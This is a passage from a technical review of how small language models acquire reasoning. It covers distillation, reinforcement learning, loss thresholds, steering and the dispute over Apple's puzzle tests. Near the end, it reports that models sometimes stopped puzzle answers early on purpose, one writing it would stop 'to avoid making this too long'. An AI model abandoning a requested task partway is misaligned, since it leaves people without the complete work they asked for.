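| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0% | 29.1% | 41.7% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 62.0% | 76.2% |
| Olmo-3-Think | 7 billion | 69.1% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7 billion | 80.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
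| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7% | 87.4% | 91.9% |

The best models now solve almost all of AIME's 30 problems, so the test can't show whether the small model is as good as the large ones. On IMO-AnswerBench, a harder set of 400 olympiad problems, VibeThinker scored 76.4%, against 78.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 83.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a remarkable result for a model of its size, though the figures are the developer's own.

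To check whether VibeThinker was relying on memorised problems, Xu and colleagues also tested it on programming contests that LeetCode, a practice website, held in April and May 2026. It passed 123 of 128 first submissions (four attempts at each of 32 problems), while Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's flagship models, passed 111. This probably doesn't show that VibeThinker is better at programming overall, because contest problems are short and self-contained, and it specialises in problems of that kind.

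The developers suggest that VibeThinker's GPQA result is weaker because reasoning compresses into few parameters, while knowledge of many facts needs a lot of them. This is plausible, but in their own table Qwen3.5-4B beat VibeThinker on GPQA by 6 points and also narrowly beat GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and scored 75.0%. Training evidently matters a great deal for the science questions too. Testing the hypothesis properly would require varying model size while keeping the training the same.

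### Reinforcement learning or distillation

The two main ways to make a small reasoning model are to apply RLVR to it directly and to distil a larger reasoning model's solutions into it. RLVR only marks each attempt right or wrong, while distillation gives the model a token to imitate at every position. A 10,000-token solution therefore provides 10,000 training signals, even if the model would never have solved the problem itself.

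DeepSeek tried both distillation from R1 and large-scale reinforcement learning on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the distilled version did clearly better than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can still work at that size, since it raised DAPO-32B's score on AIME 2024 by nearly 30 points. The comparison with distillation also leaves out the cost of training R1, which has to be done before R1 can be distilled.

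VibeThinker's developers combined the two methods, starting from the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B:

1. "Strong teacher models", which the report doesn't name, wrote several solutions to each problem. Filters removed those with wrong answers or visibly faulty steps.
2. The model imitated the whole collection for five passes, then spent two more on hard problems with solutions of at least 5,000 tokens.
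3. Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then on code, then on science. Problems that the model solved about half the time counted most.
4. The model imitated its own best solutions from step 3, and a last round of reinforcement learning taught it to follow instructions.

The published scores are only for the finished model, so they don't show how much each step contributed. But before each phase of step 3, the developers dropped the problems that the model had failed every time. Reinforcement learning therefore used problems that the model could already solve at least sometimes, and it had probably learned to solve many of them from the teachers' solutions.

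### When long solutions are hard to imitate

Small models don't always benefit from a strong teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. One set of solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought with second thoughts and changes of approach. The other came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes short ones. Both teachers have 32 billion parameters. These are the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests:

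| Student's parameters | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% |

Long solutions became the better choice somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, or between 3 and 8 billion for the Llama students. The results near the switch are shaky, since two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points separating the two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gaps for the smallest students and the largest one are harder to dismiss.

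The researchers also compared two teachers, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. Only the students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did better with the smaller teacher.

The apparent size threshold for learning to reason at length depends partly on what the student model already knows. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had much more mathematical training than the ordinary model of its size, was at less of a disadvantage with long solutions. The mix of examples also matters. When Li and colleagues mixed one part long solutions with four parts short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 45.9%, better than with either kind alone.

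VibeThinker has 3 billion parameters, the same as the students that did worse with long solutions, yet it learned from many long solutions. It was trained on broader data, with more passes through the data and reinforcement learning afterwards. The students' difficulty therefore seems to come from their brief imitation training on 7,500 problems, and the experiment doesn't show that a model of this size is too small for long reasoning.

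### A threshold of loss instead of size

Parameter count may be only a rough stand-in for how much a model has learned. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. At all three sizes, scores on the MMLU and C-Eval exams, and on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompts, began to rise once the loss fell below about 2.2. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% on (geometric) average, since e^(−2.2) ≈ 0.11.

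When scores were plotted against loss, models of different sizes fell on a single curve. On easier tests, such as answering questions about a passage in the prompt, scores improved from the start, again along one curve for all sizes.

This could explain why the 2022 threshold seemed to depend on model size. If every model in a series is trained on about the same amount of text, only the larger ones reach a low loss. A smaller model can often reach the same loss by training on more text. As Du and colleagues point out, LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation and less than a tenth of the parameters because its training text was more plentiful and better filtered.

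The 2022 threshold also has a version in terms of computation, about 10^23 training operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. On that estimate, a model with 3 billion parameters passes 10^23 operations after

10^23 / (6 × 3 × 10^9) ≈ 5.6 trillion tokens

Developers now often train small models on more text than that, so a small model from 2026 may not be below the old threshold.

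Models have also improved at a fixed size. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) ranks base models by how well they compress text, which is closely related to their loss. Lower scores are better. Minitron-4B-Base, released in 2024, scores 7.84, while Qwen3.5-4B-Base, released two years later with the same 4.2 billion parameters, scores 6.98.

Size still matters, because a small model's loss eventually falls very slowly however much text it is trained on. The value of 2.2 also applies only to one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. And the rule may have exceptions among very small models. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), toy models of most sizes acquired an ability at about the same loss, but in one test the smallest model acquired it at a somewhat higher loss.

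### Equal loss, unequal ability

A more serious exception comes from Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They took Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English, and trained it further on Basque. One version read only Basque, while 20% of the other's text was English. For the model with 13 billion parameters, the results were:

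| Further training | Perplexity on Basque text | Accuracy on Basque tests | Accuracy at finding a rule from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |

Perplexity is e^loss, so the two versions predicted Basque about equally well. The version trained only on Basque was slightly better at prediction but 7 points worse at answering questions in Basque.

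The last column suggests why. It shows scores on a test in which the model sees a few lists, each with one item picked out, such as the largest number, and has to continue the pattern. The test requires no knowledge of Basque. In a smaller Llama 2 model trained on Basque alone, the score dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and never fully recovered. The model had largely lost the ability to learn from examples in its prompt, an ability that most of the Basque exam questions relied on. This loss did not show up in its perplexity on Basque. Including English in only the first tenth of the training worked about as well as including it throughout.

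Elhady and colleagues present this result as a challenge to the loss threshold, and it does refute a broad version of that idea. But Du and colleagues kept the training text fixed, while Elhady and colleagues varied it. Loss seems to predict ability well among models trained on the same text, but when the training text differs, equal loss on one kind of text guarantees little about ability.

### What the model read before reinforcement learning

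Base models of the same size can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning, as Qwen and Llama did on Countdown. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in mathematics when they applied identical GRPO training to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and more accurate. Llama typically started with an empty answer box, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, and its scores barely changed. The researchers then tried to remove this difference.

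The researchers' remedy was mid-training, an extra stage of training on selected text between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Their Llama models read 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, and then another 20 billion with more worked solutions mixed in. They made three versions of this last stage, with long solutions, short solutions or both. These are the average scores on four mathematics tests before any reinforcement learning:

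| Llama model | Original | After 200 billion tokens | Best version after 20 billion more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 3.3% | 15.3% | 21.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 10.6% | 21.7% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 21.1% | 28.9% | 33.3% |

After mid-training, the smallest model matched an original model eight times its size. On nine other tests, mostly mathematical, it came close but remained behind. Larger models still did better after the same mid-training.

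Reinforcement learning then worked on Llama as well. The 3-billion-parameter version trained on long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B afterwards. The quality of the text mattered. In a shorter experiment, training on 20 billion tokens from one collection of mathematical web pages led to large gains in later reinforcement learning, while the same amount from another led to small gains and the same endless repetition. The benefit didn't always show in scores before reinforcement learning. Checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same, but the second improved more with reinforcement learning.

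Larger models also contributed to this success. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had cleaned up the main collection of web pages, and at least 15% of the final mixture for the long-solution version came from DeepSeek's models. OctoThinker therefore doesn't show what a small model could learn from human text alone.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with only 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems. A program generated all the training text, so they didn't need a teacher model. They controlled the number of operations in each problem and its setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

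In the first experiment, the model read 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128.
- On longer problems, pass@128 rose consistently when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally. The largest gain was 42%.
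- Training on problems much easier or much harder than that was less effective.

The researchers call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They suggest it reconciles Yue's results, which came from benchmarks that pre-training had largely covered, with the results on invented tasks.

Another experiment varied how much of the pre-training text used a second setting, which appeared only in problems with two operations. When the setting made up 0.1% of the text or less, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to solve problems in that setting. When it made up 1%, or about 100 million of 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning could, even for problems with 20 operations.

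Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On new problems of that length, pass@1 was highest when most of the budget went to mid-training and a little to reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving most of the budget to reinforcement learning worked better, and combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

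So a very small model can learn to chain many steps when it is trained on little besides arithmetic. This fits the 2022 result in which models with 40 million parameters learned addition from written steps. The finding is weaker evidence about competition mathematics, where a model has to know far more before it can learn from problems at the edge of its ability.

### Predicting a threshold by fine-tuning smaller models

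If the threshold depends on training as well as size, developers need a way to find it before they build the larger model. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, by Snell and colleagues, uses the fact that training on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, those with higher loss. More examples make it appear at a still higher loss.

They start with checkpoints of a small model that score near chance when prompted. They fine-tune copies of each on different amounts of task data and describe the results with a bent line:

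score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score before the ability appears, A is how steeply the score rises afterwards, and E is the loss at the bend. The position of the bend depends on the number of examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit k, α and C together with the bent lines, then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. With made-up values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.65, and natural logarithms, the bends would be:

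| Fine-tuning examples (D) | Loss at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 1.91 |
| 5 (an ordinary prompt) | 1.73 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.9 could observe the first three bends and estimate the fourth.

In their main test, Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would succeed. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could predict success at 4.3 times the training computation on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice on the other two tests. A fourfold range is useful but modest, because it corresponds to doubling both the parameters and the text, and successive generations of models have often differed by more.

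They also made a forecast that nobody has checked. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost nothing. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion) to do better. Far smaller models now do well on hard programming tests after different training, but this doesn't refute the forecast, which applied only to models trained like Llama 2.

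These experiments involved prompting and fine-tuning but no RLVR. For reasoning models, it would be useful to forecast when a base model will find enough right answers for reinforcement learning to work. Fine-tuning on a few solutions might provide an early sign, since priming Llama with examples of backtracking was enough to make reinforcement learning work on Countdown. But the method assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Snell and colleagues warn that this may not hold for models trained differently, for instance by distillation, and the Basque experiment shows that it can fail even when only the text differs.

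### Has the threshold vanished?

The 100-billion-parameter figure applied to prompting, in models trained on little text by current standards. It is plainly wrong as a requirement for reasoning in general. Better pre-training, mid-training and training on written reasoning steps have each lowered the size at which chains of thought help, though larger models still gain more from the same training.

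For competition mathematics, small models have still relied partly on larger ones. VibeThinker learned from stronger models before its reinforcement learning began, and OctoThinker's most successful version was trained on solutions from DeepSeek's models. The evidence that small models can learn to reason without a teacher comes from arithmetic word problems, where the model had little else to learn. OctoThinker's developers plan to build a suitable base model without distillation from strong reasoning models. This would help show whether a 3-billion-parameter model can discover how to solve olympiad problems or can only learn the method after a larger model has found it.

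## What does the training change in the model?

Benchmark scores show how much a model gained from training but not what changed to produce the gain. One way to find out is to add small pieces of the trained model's behaviour to the base model and measure how much of the gain each piece recovers.

### Borrowing a few tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained on mathematics using GRPO. They tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, taking 16 answers per problem from each model. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

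Their main tool is a decoder, a procedure for choosing each token. It runs both models on the same text:

1. Both models give probabilities for the next token.
2. If their most likely tokens differ, the decoder writes the trained model's.
3. If they agree, it samples from the base model's probabilities.

The decoder took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

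Borrowing four per cent of the tokens is a bigger change than it sounds. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, so each contained about 250 borrowed tokens, and every one of these also changed the text that the base model had to continue. The high recovery isn't very surprising either, because where the two models prefer the same token, the base model will usually write what the trained model would have written, and the result stays close to the trained model's own answer. Zhang and colleagues treat the decoder as a reference point, and their tests of smaller changes are more informative.

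### Starting with "Alright"

All 1,920 of the decoder's answers began with "Alright", because the trained model usually opens with "Alright, I have this problem". The researchers therefore made the base model start with "Alright" and gave it no other help.

| How the answer is written | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
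| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" and using its own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Decoder with the trained model's tokens | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

A single word recovers about 35% of the gain, probably because it indicates what kind of text the base model should continue. Zhang and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, *Base Models Can Reason by Taking a Cue from Training Data*, which reports a similar effect from short openings found in the training text. The 35% figure is rough, because adding ", I" to the word halved the benefit and the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

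The later replacements add another 5.2 percentage points, and few of them are reflective words. In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary content words, and only 2.6% were openings, "Wait" or the prefix "Re".

Inserting reflective words by rule lowered the base model's accuracy. It fell to 4.5% when the researchers forced "Wait" wherever the model started a new section straight after a formula, and to 0.3% when they forced it after an "Alright" opening. These rules were crude, so the results don't show what well-timed reflective words would do. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing this by keeping only the reflective replacements, at the positions where the trained model made them, but they haven't tried it.

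They did find that the base model's uncertainty predicts where training changes the model most. A classifier that used only the base model's probabilities could pick out the 10% of positions where the two models differed most. Given one such position and one other, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. So the base model is already uncertain at these positions, but it doesn't reliably choose the right token there.

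Borrowing tokens also preserved more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the decoder solved 67.5% of problems. The trained model had lost its lead over the base model by then (61.4% against 61.6%), as in the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. Mixing whole answers instead, with 92% from the trained model and the rest from the base model, solved only 61.5%. It therefore seems possible to keep the useful token choices without losing as much variety, although the decoder's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

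All the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the tests of openings and reflective words used only one pair of models. The decoder runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation per attempt than either model alone. The results also don't show that the base model could have made the borrowed choices by itself.

### Sharpening the base model's own probabilities

Researchers often describe reinforcement learning as sharpening, meaning that it makes the answers a base model already favours even more likely. If that were all it did, sampling differently from the base model should work just as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. If the base model gives a complete answer x the probability p(x), power sampling aims to choose it with a probability proportional to

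p(x)^α

They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution over each token separately. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. Opening A leads to one solution, with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to two solutions, with a probability of 30% each.

| Method | Chance of opening A | Chance of opening B |
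|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Low temperature (1/4) | 16% | 84% |
| Power sampling (α = 4) | 61% | 39% |

Low temperature favours the likelier opening, while power sampling favours the opening that leads to the likeliest complete solution.

A program can't list every possible answer, so the method approximates. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps the new version with probability

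min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)])

where q is the chance of proposing each version from the other. It does this ten times before starting the next block. On MATH-500, this required about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
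| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in coding, although GRPO had trained the model only on mathematics. But low temperature alone produced 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that this model had memorised much of MATH-500, and a method that favours highly probable text would tend to produce memorised solutions.

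Power sampling did less well when Zhang and colleagues tried it. On MATH-500, it improved three other base models by 2 to 4 points, or 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Their baseline already sampled at a lowered temperature of 0.6, which left less to gain. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent improvement. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 10.0% to 9.6% on the 2024 problems and from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 problems, where always taking the most likely token scored 13.3%. Qwen3-8B-Base did slightly worse with power sampling on both sets.

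Zhao's formula for ideal reinforcement learning suggests a reason. It multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β). If the reward were the logarithm of the answer's own probability and β were 1/3, the result would be p × p³ = p⁴, which is power sampling with α = 4. Power sampling therefore rewards an answer for being probable, whereas RLVR rewards it for being correct. Probable answers are often correct on problems that the base model usually gets right, but much less often on AIME, where the base model is wrong 90% of the time.

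The AIME test may also have put the sampler at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks but allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens, so a block could have 512 tokens instead of 192. Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more rewriting. The share of answers that ended in repetition roughly doubled, to 13.1%. A better sampler might therefore score higher, so the result doesn't rule out every form of sharpening.

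### New attention heads

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for changes inside the network. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that select which earlier tokens to take information from.

For each model, they prepared a prompt ending with that model's typical opening, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for a reasoning model, and a corrupted prompt ending with another model's opening. They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference in output and kept those that contributed most as the model's circuit. They called a head emergent if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the baseline's. Because the prompts differed mainly in their opening words, some of these heads may have more to do with style than with reasoning.

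To see whether the heads mattered, the researchers removed groups of about 5 to 10 by setting their outputs to zero. They did this in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% |
| | Emergent heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% |
| | Heads from the baseline's circuit only | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% |
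| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
| | Emergent heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
| | Heads from the baseline's circuit only | 53.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% |

Removing the emergent heads hurt the smaller model's performance but raised the larger model's AIME 2024 score by 13 points, or four problems. Removing the other group of heads raised the larger model's score by the same amount. These results don't show that the larger model's reasoning depends on its emergent heads, and Park and colleagues suggest that some of these heads may interfere with the model's reasoning.

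The researchers also followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct through two kinds of training. Supervised training on written solutions steadily added heads to the circuit. About half appeared within 100 steps, and most of them stayed. Removing about ten of the heads sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to nearly zero. GRPO added fewer heads, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated.

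Part of this contrast may come from the learning rate, which was 40 times as high in the supervised run as in the main GRPO run. The pattern also varied between models. In a small Llama model, GRPO added many more heads, spread over the early and middle layers.

Calling these heads "emergent" also overstates how new they are. Park and colleagues took the heads from an early GRPO checkpoint and halved their strength in the baseline model. The baseline's AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its MATH score rose from 56% to 63%, so the heads already affected the model's answers before training. Training changed their importance in the circuit, and a head could count as new just by crossing the researchers' cutoff.

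Qwen3-8B, which can switch its long reasoning on and off, is another reason for caution. It scored 80% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 30% with it off, but Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only when reasoning was on.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

A more demanding test is to make a base model reason without training it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity as it writes. Their method has three parts:

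1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activity using a few components, sorts the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types.
2. For each type, the researchers find a vector that makes the base model more likely to write the trained model's next token.
3. Both models then read each new problem. When they disagree about the next token, the trained model's activity indicates which type of reasoning is needed, and the matching vector steers the base model, which still writes the token itself.

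They tested nine pairs of models. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models had learned by reinforcement learning alone, the R1-Distill models had imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and QwQ-32B had done both kinds of training. These are some of the results on MATH-500:

| Trained model | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model's score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
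| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four ORZ models and 11% for the four distilled ones. In the ORZ pairs, it changed about 5–12% of tokens. The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most informative because the three pairs started and finished with similar scores.

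The researchers used two of the ORZ pairs to check that the details of the steering mattered. Full steering recovered about 77% of the gap. Steering with randomly chosen types of reasoning recovered 20–28%, and steering with random vectors of the same length made the base model worse.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Their evidence is in one respect stronger than the evidence from token replacement, because choosing among at most 15 vectors can't spell out an answer. But the trained model had to run alongside the base model throughout, and its tokens were used to make the vectors. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can reason under close guidance, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

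Steering also left 40–50% of the gap on MATH-500 unexplained in the two larger ORZ pairs. The base models' scores may be too low. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 69% on GSM8K, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B scored 77%, so some of the recovered accuracy could come from answering in a suitable format. For distillation, the researchers acknowledge that low recovery could mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

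### A backtracking direction in the base model

One distilled model does seem to have reused something from its base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They had both models read the distilled model's reasoning and recorded their activity 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked. Subtracting the average activity gave a direction:

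backtracking direction = average activity before backtracking − average activity overall

The directions from the two models were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). When the researchers added the base model's direction to the distilled model's activity, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither direction had this effect in the base model.

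The base model therefore already represented a signal relevant to backtracking but didn't use it to backtrack. Distillation apparently connected this signal to a new response. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 was the only family whose base models never used reflective phrases. It doesn't contradict Venhoff and colleagues, since a new mechanism can use an existing signal.

It isn't clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so it seems to be more than a code for that word. But it is present in much of the model's activity, including places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals involved. They studied only one pair of models and measured backtracking mainly by counting words.

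### How many weights change?

If reinforcement learning mostly redirects existing abilities, it might need to change only a small part of the network. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged (86% in R1-Zero), while supervised training left only 6–15% unchanged.

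The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network. In two experiments, the researchers retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. More than 90% of the weights ended up the same as in the fully trained model, and accuracy was as good or slightly better. The sets of weights changed in runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

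Some of the weights counted as unchanged may have changed slightly, however. The researchers treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models store weights in a format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can hide a smaller change. Such small changes are likely because reinforcement learning often uses a very low learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers close to those the model already gives.

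If training changed 14% of R1-Zero's 671 billion parameters, it still changed about 94 billion of them. The changes within each weight matrix were nearly full-rank in the models the researchers checked, so no small set of patterns describes them exactly. A simpler change might still produce most of the improvement. Venhoff and colleagues cite work in which rank-one adapters, which make the simplest kind of change to a matrix, recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance.

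### Is there a new mechanism?

Emergence in the mechanistic sense, which follows the criterion of Krakauer and colleagues, requires a new and simpler mechanism that explains the behaviour. The candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Is it compact? | Does changing it change behaviour? | Did it exist before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent attention heads | Fairly: researchers removed 5 to 10 at a time | Yes, but removing them sometimes helps | The heads did, with less importance |
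| Steering vectors | Yes: 5 to 15 per model | Yes, they make a base model more accurate | Largely, in models trained by reinforcement learning |
| Backtracking direction | Yes: a single direction | Only in the distilled model | The direction did, but the response to it did not |
| Changed weights | No: often billions | Retraining only these gives nearly the same model | Yes, with different values |

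None of these is a clear case of a new mechanism. The steering results come closest to a compact explanation, but they suggest that training reuses existing mechanisms rather than creating new ones, at least for reinforcement learning. The best evidence of something new comes from distillation, where the backtracking response was absent from the base model and steering recovered little of the gain.

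Reinforcement learning could still have created a new mechanism for choosing what to do at each point in a solution. Venhoff and colleagues can read this choice from the trained model's activity, but they haven't identified the components that produce it. Until those components are identified, a researcher has to run the trained model to find out when it will check a result or change its approach.

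## How well does the reasoning hold on harder and unfamiliar problems?

Competition scores are a poor measure of how well models reason as problems grow, because nobody can make an AIME problem slightly longer without changing something else about it. Puzzles are a better test, and in June 2025 researchers at Apple used them to argue that reasoning models fail completely once a problem passes a certain size. Their paper started a dispute over whether the models had failed at reasoning or only at writing out long answers without mistakes.

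### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles whose rules stay the same at every size and wrote programs that check each move.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves |
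| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI doesn't show. Each model gave 25 answers at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

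On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Both kinds scored zero on the largest puzzles, although the reasoning models' scores fell to zero at a slightly larger size.

The reasoning models' chains of thought grew with the size of the puzzle, then became shorter as the models approached this collapse, even though most were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

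Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. This surprised them, because following a method should take much less computation than discovering one.

### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, which raised two main objections to the puzzles and added a small experiment.

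The first was about output length. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for a 12-disk tower takes about 41,000 tokens, and the solution for a 13-disk tower takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Models also sometimes stopped early on purpose, and one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A program that checks only the list of moves marks such an answer as a failure.

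The second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models got zero for not solving those versions.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than list all 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he could not afford enough trials to estimate their accuracy reliably.

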